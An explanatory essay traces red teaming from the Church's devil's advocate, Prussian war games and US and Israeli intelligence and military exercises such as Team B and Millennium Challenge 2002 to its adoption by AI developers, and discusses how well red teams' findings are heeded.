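# Military and intelligence red teaming as the model for AI red-team exercises

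## What red teaming is and where it came from

Red teaming is the practice of appointing people, called the red team, to attack or argue against the plans, conclusions or systems of the organisation they serve. The blue team is the side that defends, or that wrote the plan being tested. Armies and intelligence agencies developed the practice, computer-security specialists adapted it, and AI developers now apply it to their models.

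The case for red teaming is that organisations judge their own work badly. Micah Zenko, an American security researcher who interviewed more than 200 people for his book *Red Team*, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' launch event for the book that "you can't grade your own homework". Colleagues who spend long days together come to share assumptions, junior staff learn what their superiors want to hear, and the people who drafted a plan want it to succeed.

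The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming more formally as the "independent application" of structured, creative and critical ways of thinking to help someone reach a better decision or make a sounder product. This definition does not mention an enemy. The ministry calls a group that plays the adversary a "red cell" and notes that people often confuse it with a red team. American writers tend to use "red team" for both.

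### Three activities under one name

Zenko (2015), in *Red Team*, sorts the field into simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analyses.

A simulation rehearses a coming event or operation. Before the New York City Marathon, the police commissioner's office gathers 40 or 50 people, including borough commanders, the bomb squad, federal agents and the race organisers, and gives them invented emergencies to handle. For example, a drone carrying a package might appear over a bridge on the route, or a hundred runners might faint at mile 16. The participants must respond with the resources they would actually have. At the session Zenko attended, officers who had guarded the race for years learned that the organisers could divert it at any point and had alternative finish lines ready.

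A vulnerability probe is an authorised attempt to break into or defeat a real system to find its weaknesses. In one series of tests, US homeland-security staff tried to carry fake explosives and guns through passenger screening at six airports. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to the count Zenko gave at the Council on Foreign Relations.

Intelligence analysts use alternative analysis to test a prevailing judgement against other explanations. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the Obama administration had three separate red teams examine the judgement that he was living there, according to Craghill's review of *Red Team* for the Royal Air Force.

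These activities produce different kinds of evidence. A tester who gets a gun past the screeners has demonstrated a weakness. An alternative analysis produces an argument, which a decision-maker can dismiss, and the value of a simulation depends heavily on how its referees judge each move. Resistance to red teaming also varies with its target. Six months after the book came out, Zenko reported in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners* that leaders will let a red team examine their operations but resist when it questions the assumptions behind them, and that they prefer studying rivals to studying themselves. In military commands, he wrote, many intelligence analysts train to think like the enemy, but no more than a handful look for flaws in the command's own campaign plan.

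### The devil's advocate

Zenko begins his history of red teaming with the Catholic Church, which gave one official the job of opposing every proposed saint. Accounts differ on when this began. The summary of Zenko's book places the official in the eleventh century. *Friendly Fire*, Hoffman's (2015) review of the book, dates the office to the thirteenth century, and the UK Ministry of Defence dates it to 1587, under Pope Sixtus V.

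Church legislation supports the ministry's date. Sixtus created the Congregation of Rites, the body of cardinals that judged candidates for sainthood, by a bull of January 1588, which the papal chancery still counted as 1587. The official who opposed candidates there was formally called the promoter of the faith and nicknamed the "devil's advocate". A promoter had already appeared in a case under Leo X, earlier in the sixteenth century, but Sixtus placed the work in a permanent institution. The earlier dates probably reflect the popes' gradual takeover of saint-making from local bishops between the late tenth and the thirteenth century.

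The candidate's supporters started a case by collecting testimony about the person's life, writings and miracles. The promoter went through the file and wrote down every objection he could find, such as a gap in the testimony, a sign of vanity or doctrinal error, or a natural explanation for a supposedly miraculous cure. The supporters' lawyer had to answer in writing. The cardinals advised the pope only after this exchange, which could run to several rounds. Zenko told The Parallax, in *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, that some cases lasted more than a century because successive advocates kept finding new material.

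The promoter argued against the candidate whatever he privately believed, so nobody could read his opposition as disloyalty. But David Priess, a former US government analyst who reviewed Zenko's book in Skeptic's *Advocatus Diaboli*, joked that "the church's red team wasn't nearly red enough". The promoter could dispute a particular miracle, but not whether miracles happen at all.

In January 1983 John Paul II changed the procedure for canonizing saints in the constitution *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*. The main critical work passed to officials called relators, who supervise the writing of a historical dossier on each candidate. The promoter of the faith lost his adversarial function but kept his title and a smaller job, chairing the meeting of theologians who vote on the case and reporting on it. Priess is therefore wrong to write that the pope abolished the position altogether, as is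 Zenko to write that he "basically did away with" it. Both also point to the surge of new saints after the reform, but this is weaker evidence for the value of an official opponent than it seems, because the same pope cut the number of miracles a candidate needed, as Priess notes.

### Kriegsspiel and the colours red and blue

Red teaming's use of an opponent who can manoeuvre, hide and win comes from the Prussian war game, or *Kriegsspiel*, rather than from the devil's advocate, who only argued. Georg von Reisswitz, a young artillery officer, published the game's best-known rules in 1824, and the chief of the Prussian general staff recommended it to the army. A session ran roughly as follows.

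1. The umpire laid out a detailed topographic map, at a scale of about 1:8,000, and gave each side a situation and an objective. Earlier war games had mostly used boards divided into squares, like chess.
2. Small blocks, red for one army and blue for the other, stood for bodies of troops. Their makers cut them to the map's scale, so that a battalion took up as much of the map as it would of the ground.
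3. The players did not command the blocks directly. They wrote orders to the umpire, as a general would write to subordinates, and the umpire moved the troops as far as real troops could have gone in a turn of two minutes.
4. The umpire put on the map only those units that the other side could have seen. Each commander therefore had to decide on partial and sometimes outdated reports.
5. When troops met, the umpire threw dice and consulted tables of likely losses, which varied with weapon, range and terrain.

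The umpire also ruled on whatever the tables left out. Later Prussian officers found the tables slow, and in 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed replacing them and the dice with the umpire's experience. Games became faster and depended more on one person's judgement. In modern exercises, a control group, or white cell, does the umpire's work. The *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), from CART, a red-teaming centre at the University at Albany, defines this group as the "coordinators or facilitators" of the activity.

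Kriegsspiel had free play, meaning that the opposing side could choose its own moves and might win. It differed from modern red teaming because both sides were there to train officers, and neither was assigned to expose flaws in the army's actual plans. Wargaming and red teaming remain distinct but closely related. *Forgotten ADF red teaming and alternative analysis*, an article on the Australian defence forces' education site, The Forge, treats wargaming as one tool of red teaming and recommends using the two together because each can offset weaknesses in the other.

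The dated evidence for the name "red team" points to the United States in the early 1960s, though some writers trace it to the blocks used in Prussian war games. The earliest example Zenko could find is from 1963, when a political columnist described a visit to the office of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary. McNamara was using a red team on a Pentagon procurement decision and called its members his devil's advocates. Zenko thinks the term was then only a few years old and derives the colour from the Soviet Red Army, against which American analysts were testing the defence of NATO. Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety* gives the same origin.

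The colours are older than the phrase "red team". They appeared on the Prussian blocks, and American war planners between the world wars used blue for the United States and other colours for possible enemies, with red for Britain. Cold War analysts inherited the habit of setting blue against another colour, and red was the obvious choice for the Soviet Union. To show that the phrase is also Prussian, someone would have to find it in use in the long interval between Reisswitz and McNamara, and Zenko's search found nothing earlier than 1963.

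### Computer security

Computer security adopted the vulnerability probe. By the early 1970s, US Air Force specialists were breaking into shared military computers to show that users could reach one another's secrets, and companies later began hiring outsiders to do the same to their networks. The most common form is the penetration test, in which authorised hackers look for exploitable flaws. Engineers at Slack, the workplace-messaging company, distinguish this from a red-team exercise. Their red team starts with a goal, such as reaching important data, and uses any means a real attacker might, including fraudulent emails to staff. The exercise therefore also tests whether the defenders notice the attack and how they respond. Clients can easily spoil either kind of exercise. Zenko told The Parallax that they often set the scope of a penetration test "so narrow as to be pointless", or warn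 employees about fraudulent emails just before it begins. AI developers borrowed mainly from computer-security red teaming, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces back to the military.

### The British guides

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Guide*, first published in 2010 and revised in January 2013, covered the use of independent red teams to support decision-making. NATO based its own handbook largely on the Guide, though it calls the practice "alternative analysis". In 2021 the ministry replaced the Guide with its *Red Teaming Handbook*, which kept a part on the "traditional" use of independent red teams and set out duties for both the team and the decision-makers it supports.

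The commander or other sponsor sets the question and scope and authorises the work. The sponsor must also be ready to act on the findings and must prepare the rest of the organisation for criticism. The UK Ministry of Defence prefers a team formed for one project to a permanent one. It suggests four to eight members, ideally six, with a mixture of specialists and clear thinkers who do not know the subject. Smaller teams lack variety, and individuals contribute less in larger ones.

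The team leader chooses the methods and makes sure members get the information they need. In one method, the assumptions review, members mark every assumption in a plan, including unstated ones, which words like "typically" or "generally" often conceal. They ask what evidence supports each assumption, when it would fail and how its failure would affect the plan. They then rate it as supported, caveated or unsupported, and the planners must rework any part of the plan that depends on an unsupported assumption. The team reports to the sponsor, and usually to the planners as well, in fair and impersonal terms, without leaving out "the hard truths".

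By 2021 the ministry had concluded that a formal red team was often impractical. Such teams take time to assemble, overstretched units cannot spare the people, and events may move faster than the team can. The ministry also cited the Chilcot Inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq War, which in 2016 criticised the certainty of the pre-war intelligence and called the planning "wholly inadequate". If poor reasoning is that widespread, an occasional team of six will miss most of it. The Handbook therefore centres on a "red team mindset" and on quick techniques that anyone can apply to everyday work. In one, everyone in a meeting speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the most senior speak last. In another, a colleague who had little part in drafting a plan argues that it will fail and explains why.

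Hoffman had made a similar argument in 2015, based on nearly 30 years of working with the US Marine Corps. The Corps was training about 20 specialist red teamers, while about 400 future commanders and planners attended its schools each year. Hoffman feared that officers would leave hard thinking to the specialists, and wanted the larger group to learn it.

The change sacrifices independence, the first quality in the ministry's own definition, because a planner with a red-team mindset is still judging his or her own plan. The ministry partly concedes this when it describes playing devil's advocate against one's own plan as "tricky mental gymnastics". It also warns that a token challenge can do harm, because planners become more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested. The ministry has not given up on separate challengers. By 2023 it had an office, SONAC, whose work included having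 "independent and diverse voices" test strategies before the ministry carried them out, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills wargaming and red teaming how the MOD is challenging defence thinking* (2023).

### Zenko's six best practices

Zenko drew his best practices from interviews and seventeen case studies. They record what experienced people believe works, and no one has tested them by comparing organisations that follow them with others that do not. Zenko is frank about one bias in the material: consultants tell only stories of success, and blame the client for the rest. His own views have also moved a little. In 2025, after a decade of advising organisations, Zenko, in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, wrote that nearly anyone can learn to do it, which brings him closer to the British Handbook. He still parts from it on frequency, since he would keep red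 teaming for rare and weighty decisions and begin as soon as there is an idea to examine. The six practices, which Hoffman lists in full, are these:

1. The boss must buy in, because a red team without visible support from the top gets neither resources nor access, and nobody listens to its results.
2. The team should stand far enough outside the group it examines to stay objective, yet close enough to understand it and get a hearing.
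3. Its members should be fearless sceptics with finesse, since even a correct criticism fails if its delivery makes people stop listening.
4. The team should have a large stock of techniques and vary them, so that its thinking does not settle into a routine of its own.
5. The organisation must be willing to hear bad news and act on it, and a leader who will not do so should not commission a red team.
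6. Leaders should red team just enough and no more, though Priess, in Skeptic, objects that Zenko gives them little help in judging how much that is.

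## How military and intelligence red teams work and where they failed

A red team's work has three stages. First, the sponsor gives it a mandate that sets what it will test, who its members are and whom it reports to. The team then carries out the exercise, which may be writing a contrary analysis or fighting a simulated war. Finally, someone has to decide what to do with the findings. Zenko's six practices touch on all three stages, but he based them mostly on what practitioners told him. Documents survive from the American and Israeli cases below, which went wrong at different points.

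### The mandate

On 4 October 1973 the US intelligence agencies jointly reported that a major Arab-Israeli war "remains unlikely for the immediate future". Egypt and Syria attacked Israel two days later. William Colby, who had been director of central intelligence for a month, accepted that the agencies had failed mainly by misreading the facts they had. He told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that they needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus, and he assigned his staff to design one.

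The staff began with trials. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, had one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham also proposed adding an "artificial" dissent, in a labelled annex, to estimates that passed unanimously year after year. The staff then interviewed current and former intelligence managers about making the devil's advocate role permanent, and most disliked the idea.

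Some thought the role was inherently false and pushed a person towards "increasingly extreme positions", partly because everyone present knows that he is acting. One official asked what a policymaker should do, other than worry, with a contrary view that the agencies had no grounds for accepting. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of national estimates, expected such papers to confuse policymakers. He said that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are. Many managers preferred to have colleagues question a draft as it moved up through the ranks. The staff noticed that the options managers found most acceptable were generally those least likely to change anything.

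Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, partly answered Carver. He thought the challenger should address the analysts, not the policymakers, and remind the analysts of what they might have overlooked. Such a challenger would need a different perspective more than expert knowledge. In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, proposed to Colby, as a compromise, that a senior officer act as devil's advocate on any paper that was unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. The known records contain no decision by Colby, and the proposal lapsed.

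Psychologists have since tested the complaint about artificiality. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere minority with three versions of a devil's advocate, and measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that participants produced. Participants knew that the advocate held the assigned position, knew that he did not, or did not know what he thought. The sincere minority led to better results than all three versions. In an earlier experiment, an advocate's arguments mainly prompted people to think of further support for what they already believed, which may explain the difference. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, a study of student groups, draws the same conclusion from the research to date.

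Of the three advocates, one believed the case he argued, yet he still did worse than a dissenter whom nobody had appointed. This suggests that the appointment itself weakens the challenge, perhaps because listeners can attribute the objection to the role. The officials of 1974 were therefore right that assigned dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent. The experiment did not test their other fears, about extreme positions and confused policymakers. It also does not settle what an agency should do when all its analysts agree and it must choose between an appointed dissenter and none. A 1977 CIA study described one use of a devil's advocate on a national estimate as "very useful", though several people interviewed for the study wanted to keep the technique for important questions with real uncertainty.

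The CIA set up a permanent team to challenge its thinking only after another surprise, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within days George Tenet, the director, ordered the creation of the Red Cell, a small group drawn mainly from the agency's own analysts. Its mandate was to think unconventionally about any relevant subject, not just to play the enemy as its name implies, and to write papers "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, it wrote about what might follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile.

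That wording deals with Carver's objection, since readers who know a paper is meant to provoke will not mistake it for the agency's judgement. It also makes the paper easy to set aside. The Red Cell was still at work two decades later, so the agency has at least accepted it, which it never did with the 1974 proposal. But its survival is weak evidence of influence, given what Colby's staff had noticed about the options managers prefer.

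A mandate also sets a red team's membership and the question it must answer, and the Team B exercises of 1976 show how much can depend on these choices. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, wanted independent experts to compete with the government analysts who estimated Soviet nuclear strength. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, had put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Bush and a committee of the board picked three "B teams", each of which worked on the same subject as an "A team" of government analysts.

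The B teams on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively with their counterparts and attracted no publicity. The board had proposed a military question for the third team too, but that team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, took on the much broader subject of Soviet objectives. It wrote a long attack on the analysts and their methods. Someone leaked its conclusions to the press after the 1976 presidential election, and opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, took them up.

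Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, complained that the members of Pipes's team had all "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". Those views could easily influence their answer because they were asked about Soviet intentions. Evidence from missile tests can narrow a dispute about accuracy, but a government's intentions are much harder to check. One forecast that could be checked was badly wrong. The team expected perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, and there were 235. Pipes maintained in 2003 that later evidence had vindicated the team's central claim, that Soviet nuclear strategy differed from America's. The political scientist Richard Betts thinks Pipes wrongly compared Soviet plans for fighting a nuclear war with American hopes of avoiding one.

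Pipes's team differed from the other two in both its membership and its question, so comparing the teams cannot show whether the membership or the question did more damage. The presidential commission on intelligence about Iraq's weapons blamed the team's hard-line slant. In 2005 it called for contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that they must not take only the harder line, as Team B had.

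### The exercise

Millennium Challenge 2002 had a better mandate. Congress ordered the exercise, and General Buck Kernan, the head of US Joint Forces Command, chose a known sceptic to lead the red side. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), it took two years and $250 million to prepare and involved 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live troops. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* states that the exercise was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating an enemy quickly through better information and close coordination.

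The blue side had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, and the red side had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. Van Riper played a rogue commander in a Gulf country resembling Iraq or Iran, in a scenario set in 2007. He had reason to be wary, because in a game the year before, the control group had told him that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander never knew where they were. When he complained, the command promised him an honest contest next time. Kernan repeated the promise in public, saying "this is free play" and that red could win.

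Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum whose last point was a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. He sent sensitive orders by courier and had airfields signal with lights, so that blue would have no radio traffic to intercept. When the American fleet was in range, his forces fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives made suicide attacks. The barrage overwhelmed the fleet's defences within about ten minutes. Zenko puts the loss at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

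*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a secret report that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, explains how the control group reached its official count of four. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had reviewed the hits and judged that the losses included major warships and amphibious ships. The control group ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them of either type. Van Riper wrote that it worked backwards from the smallest number of ships blue needed to continue. The figure of 19 is therefore the strike's result in the simulation, and four is the result the organisers allowed to stand.

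In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, a Pentagon briefing that September, Kernan defended the organisers. He argued partly that real paratroopers and Marines were waiting to rehearse a landing, which could not go ahead if the fleet stayed sunk. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the services needed them elsewhere. He also questioned the strike itself, because the simulated fleet had been in plain view of the enemy instead of beyond the horizon. The live ships had to keep to training lanes close to the American coast, and the computers had moved the simulated fleet to match. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

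These are serious points. Van Riper concedes in his report that a software fault had prevented blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, though the naval expert thought that correcting it would save only one ship, a cruiser. The famous ten minutes are therefore poor evidence of how a real fleet would have fared, but better evidence that blue had not expected the enemy to attack first, with simple means, and that much needed testing again.

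The need to hold the landing also explains why the organisers refloated the ships, but not everything they did afterwards. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. A rule change that day allowed blue, but not red, to start ground combat at night. Van Riper's report records the following orders and rulings, among others.

| Date | What the organisers ordered | Reason or circumstances |
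|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Red must switch on its air-defence radars so that blue can find and destroy them, and later switch off any that survive | The live landing had to go ahead on schedule |
| 29 July | Red may not use chemical weapons | The enemy commander would not behave like this |
| 1 August | Red may not use chemical weapons (second request) | Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise |
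| 5 August | Red must surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue lacked the strength to plan attacks on all four |
| 5–9 August | The script supplies the red commander's location each day until blue kills him | Blue's sensors had failed to find him |

The control group also forbade red to fire on blue's troop-carrying aircraft, according to Zenko. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. His report rates how much each restriction would distort an assessment of the concepts. He called some effects minor but judged the scripting fatal, because from 29 July blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and win. He concluded that the exercise could still count as training, but not as evidence for the concepts.

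Kernan denied this. "We did not preconceive anything," he told reporters, though he regretted using the words "free play". His command's 752-page final report, which went unpublished for about a decade, contradicts him. In a passage that Zenko quotes, the command admitted that red's freedom was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured a blue victory. In the same report, it rated the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful", according to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

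Zenko writes that senior officials told the press that every major concept had passed. Kernan's briefing was more cautious. He put forward only two of the four main concepts and said that another, effects-based operations, was not ready. But the organisers had given the exercise two incompatible purposes, because rehearsing live troops requires a timetable and testing an idea requires an opponent who can upset that timetable. Kernan partly recognised this when he said he would rather test concepts in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and repeat a game without wasting the troops' time.

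Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, call the exercise a "poster child" for how not to run a war game. Anderson had served on the red side. Zenko is less harsh, noting that Van Riper arrived already convinced the concepts were dangerous and that some participants learned a great deal. Bell, the losing commander, said red had "sunk my damn navy", and he estimated that he set up at least 20 red teams in later commands.

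### The findings

Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and never received a reply, according to Zenko. Kernan said at his briefing that he had read it and would weigh it with the other data. Releasing even a censored version to the public took eleven years and reviews by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

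Israel's experience in 2023 is harder to judge, because there the warnings did reach the people in charge. After its own surprise in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assessments. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely". According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the television station Channel 12, the head of the unit gave four warnings in the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October:

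- On 21 September he sent a note to senior military and political decision-makers.
- On 26 September he sent them another.
- On the same day he made the argument in a speech at the intelligence branch's annual assessment session.
- On 27 September he repeated it at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

The prevailing view was that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He was right that a confrontation was coming and that the prevailing view was unsound. But the quoted passages give no date and do not describe the form or scale of the attack, in which thousands of men crossed the border fence.

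The evidence is also limited because the letter Channel 12 quoted was written on 3 December, when everyone knew what had happened, and the officer had an obvious interest in showing that he had spoken up. The notes themselves would be better evidence. A list of the unit's earlier warnings would also help, since an office whose job is to contradict the consensus will sometimes be right by chance, and its readers may have learned to discount it. The letter suggests that the officer believed what he argued. If so, he resembled the advocate in the experiment by Nemeth and colleagues who sincerely held the assigned position and still did less for the participants' solutions than an unappointed dissenter.

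His warnings also raise the American official's 1974 question of what a leader should do with a contrary view. A general who took the notes seriously could have strengthened the border force or asked for more intelligence on Hamas's plans. As far as the report shows, nobody had to choose between such steps or explain why they were unnecessary.

Alexandra Gerber, a researcher at RAND, describes the same gap at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026), Gerber recalls serving on the command's red team in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans then assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions, and both proved wrong. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power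 until December 2024.

According to Gerber, the planners acknowledged the alternatives but did not build them into formal plans. They had no procedure for writing a contingency plan without an explicit order, and no incentive to complicate their work. No rule required them to show the alternatives to the commander. Her article shows that an organisation can fail to act on a good objection even when nobody rejects it, but it can't establish how often the team was right, because Gerber was a member of the team and chose two challenges that turned out well.

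Teams of this kind have since become rarer. The US Army founded a school for red teamers in 2004, after the planning failures in Iraq, and within a decade many of the military's regional and functional commands used its methods. The Army closed the school in 2021 and named no successor. Gerber writes that many commands kept the cells that imitate an adversary but disbanded the standing teams that examined the command's own reasoning. She attributes this to shortages of time and money and to dislike of being challenged. This fits Zenko's observation that leaders prefer studying their rivals to studying themselves.

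Gerber's main proposal is to require staff to present red-team findings to the commander, and planners to record their reasons for setting any finding aside. She models this on Intelligence Community Directive 203. By her account, its 2015 revision requires analysts to identify their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they rejected them. She would also have planners audit their assumptions whenever they update a plan. Only commands with continuous, high-stakes planning, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, would have permanent red teams, while others could bring in outside reviewers.

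Compulsory answers are much older than the directive, since the lawyers for a proposed saint had to answer the Church's devil's advocate in writing. Gerber offers no evidence that the directive has improved intelligence judgements, and hurried planners could satisfy a similar rule with a stock paragraph. But by her account, nobody at Central Command in 2013 had to give a written reason for dismissing a warning. With such a rule, the commander would at least know that a dispute existed, and there would be a record of who dismissed the warning and why.

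## How AI developers adopted red teaming

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018) proposed red teaming as one defence against people who would use AI to do harm. The report grew out of an Oxford workshop with specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It described red teaming as a "common tool in cybersecurity and military practice", in which security experts or members of an organisation attack the organisation's systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and a blue team may respond.

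"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, described AI-assisted hacking and adversarial machine learning as especially suitable for red teaming. Many of the fears about AI-assisted hacking were still hypothetical, and staged attacks could show how much skill an attacker would need. Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs designed to fool a model, such as an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers had published many theoretical papers on such attacks but had barely begun to test systems in real use.

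An appendix lists open questions about the method. The first is what the history of red-team exercises can teach. The others are whether an exercise can find most of the serious vulnerabilities in an AI system, who should run it, how to get organisations to take up the lessons, and how to share those lessons without instructing attackers. The military record is relevant to several of these questions. For example, planners at US Central Command left their red team's sound objections out of their plans. But the appendix does not answer the question about history, and the same group's next report did not return to it.

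### The 2020 proposal

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) gave red teaming a different purpose, which was to help developers make verifiable claims. The 59-author report defined these as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether anyone followed them. The report compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity. Red teaming was the second of its ten recommendations.

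Section 2.2 of the report begins with the problem of "unknown unknowns", the flaws and risks that a developer has not thought of. Developers often fail to foresee accidents and deliberate misuse, and people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. Few AI companies had staff with expertise in threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. The report also describes existing red-teaming methods as insufficient for AI.

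"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) defined a red-team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often carried out by dedicated teams who think and work like attackers. It recommended that organisations developing AI run such exercises on their own systems and share their best practices and tools.

Because AI systems differ widely in their risks, the paper argued that a developer with enough money should have its own experts. It also proposed a community of red teamers from different companies and backgrounds, focused on one well-defined kind of AI. Language models were a possible choice because their developers had already discussed risks with one another in 2019. Members could publish best practices, study cases together, hold workshops and argue for helpful policies. They would notice when the same attack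 worked against several companies and could warn others. Small developers could also share the cost of a team that none of them could afford alone.

The paper left two questions open: how much of AI such a group should cover, and how it should handle proprietary information. The answers depend on each other. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, could gain a great deal by pooling what they know, but may not want to reveal it to close competitors. As a fallback, the paper suggested shared outlets for non-proprietary information.

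*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warns in a footnote that collaboration might make everyone's methods too similar and so create "a false sense of security". Zenko similarly advises individual teams to vary their techniques. The danger is greater across an industry, because a blind spot in a common method leaves the same flaw undiscovered at every company. If companies use different methods, one team may catch what another misses. In 2021, Avin and several co-authors presented the report's mechanisms to a wider scientific readership in *Science*.

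### Evidence for outsiders

A military red team advises a commander. The 2020 proposal suggested that a laboratory's red team could also serve outsiders, since knowing that the team exists could give them grounds to trust the laboratory's claims about safety and security, but only "to the extent that effective red teaming practices exist and are demonstrably employed".

To judge a red-team exercise, an outsider would need to know what the team was free to attack, who could overrule it and what became of its findings. Knowing who led the team would not be enough. In 2002 US Joint Forces Command could truthfully have told the public that a known sceptic led its red team, even though the exercise's organisers scripted that team's defeat.

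A company that intends to use red-team results as public evidence also has a reason to set an easy test or publish selectively, unlike a commander, who learns of a weakness in private and can simply fix it. Brundage and colleagues noted in their section on accidents that developers have an incentive to report mainly good news.

Section 2.2 also departs from the older practice by using computer security as its model. Its precedent for shared knowledge is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. It does not mention armies or intelligence agencies, even though the paper's authors included two researchers from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, and one from RAND, which had run Cold War simulations for the US government. They probably chose computer security because a person trying to misuse a model is more like a hacker than an enemy general. As a result, the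 section has little on the problems that ruined the military exercises, such as referees who protect the sponsor's plan.

### From plans to models

The 2020 definition still covered plans and organisations. Official and industry definitions soon dropped both.

| Year | Source | What the red team examines |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Brundage and colleagues | An organisation's systems and practices |
| 2020 | Brundage and colleagues | A plan, organisation or technical system |
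| 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | AI systems and products |
| 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | An AI system |

President Joe Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. It defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. This was close to the 2020 wording, with "testing effort" in place of "effort" and "an AI system" in place of the plan, organisation or technical system. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

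Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The forum's *What is Red Teaming?* gives the industry's definition: a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. It adds that the work often extends to data, infrastructure and applications.

The forum's four examples are narrower than its definition. Microsoft's staff probed GPT-4 and then the Bing chatbot built on it. OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts to test GPT-4. Google DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another, and Anthropic asked biosecurity experts to find out whether its model could help someone cause harm. The forum described tests of models, a chatbot and the safeguards around them, but no team that examined its own company's plans or how the company made decisions.

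Subhabrata Majumdar and two colleagues argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming has lost its original purpose. They say it began as a critical-thinking exercise to challenge a project's assumptions before anyone committed to it, whereas AI companies test what they have already built. By then a company has decided what problem to solve, which data to use and how people will use the product, and any of those decisions can cause a failure.

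One proposal divides red teaming into two levels. Model red teaming would continue the present search for bad behaviour. System red teaming would follow a project through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and make the project's backers state what the system must never do. At retirement, it would examine what happens to stored data and to people who still depend on the system. If testers found a flaw in the model, the team would re-examine the whole project, and testers would use what the team learned about how people use the product to help decide what to try.

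AI developers borrowed red teaming from computer security, where it was already narrow, rather than cutting down a broader kind themselves. Military exercises were not always broad either, since officers did not use Kriegsspiel to question the army's plans.

The stronger complaint is practical. Someone who attacks a finished model can show that it gives dangerous answers, but has no occasion to ask whether the release schedule leaves time to fix them. Companies may also be more comfortable with this narrow task because, in Zenko's experience, leaders dislike having their assumptions questioned.

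There is still a good case for keeping the task narrow, because the results are easier to check. In its contribution to the Frontier Model Forum's document, Anthropic called AI red teaming "more art than science" and argued for a process that others can repeat, so that the results reflect what a model can do and allow fair comparisons between models. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, engineers can repeat the request, change the model and test whether the change worked. Criticism of a company's strategy can seldom be checked this way, which was also a difficulty in the Team B dispute over Soviet intentions.

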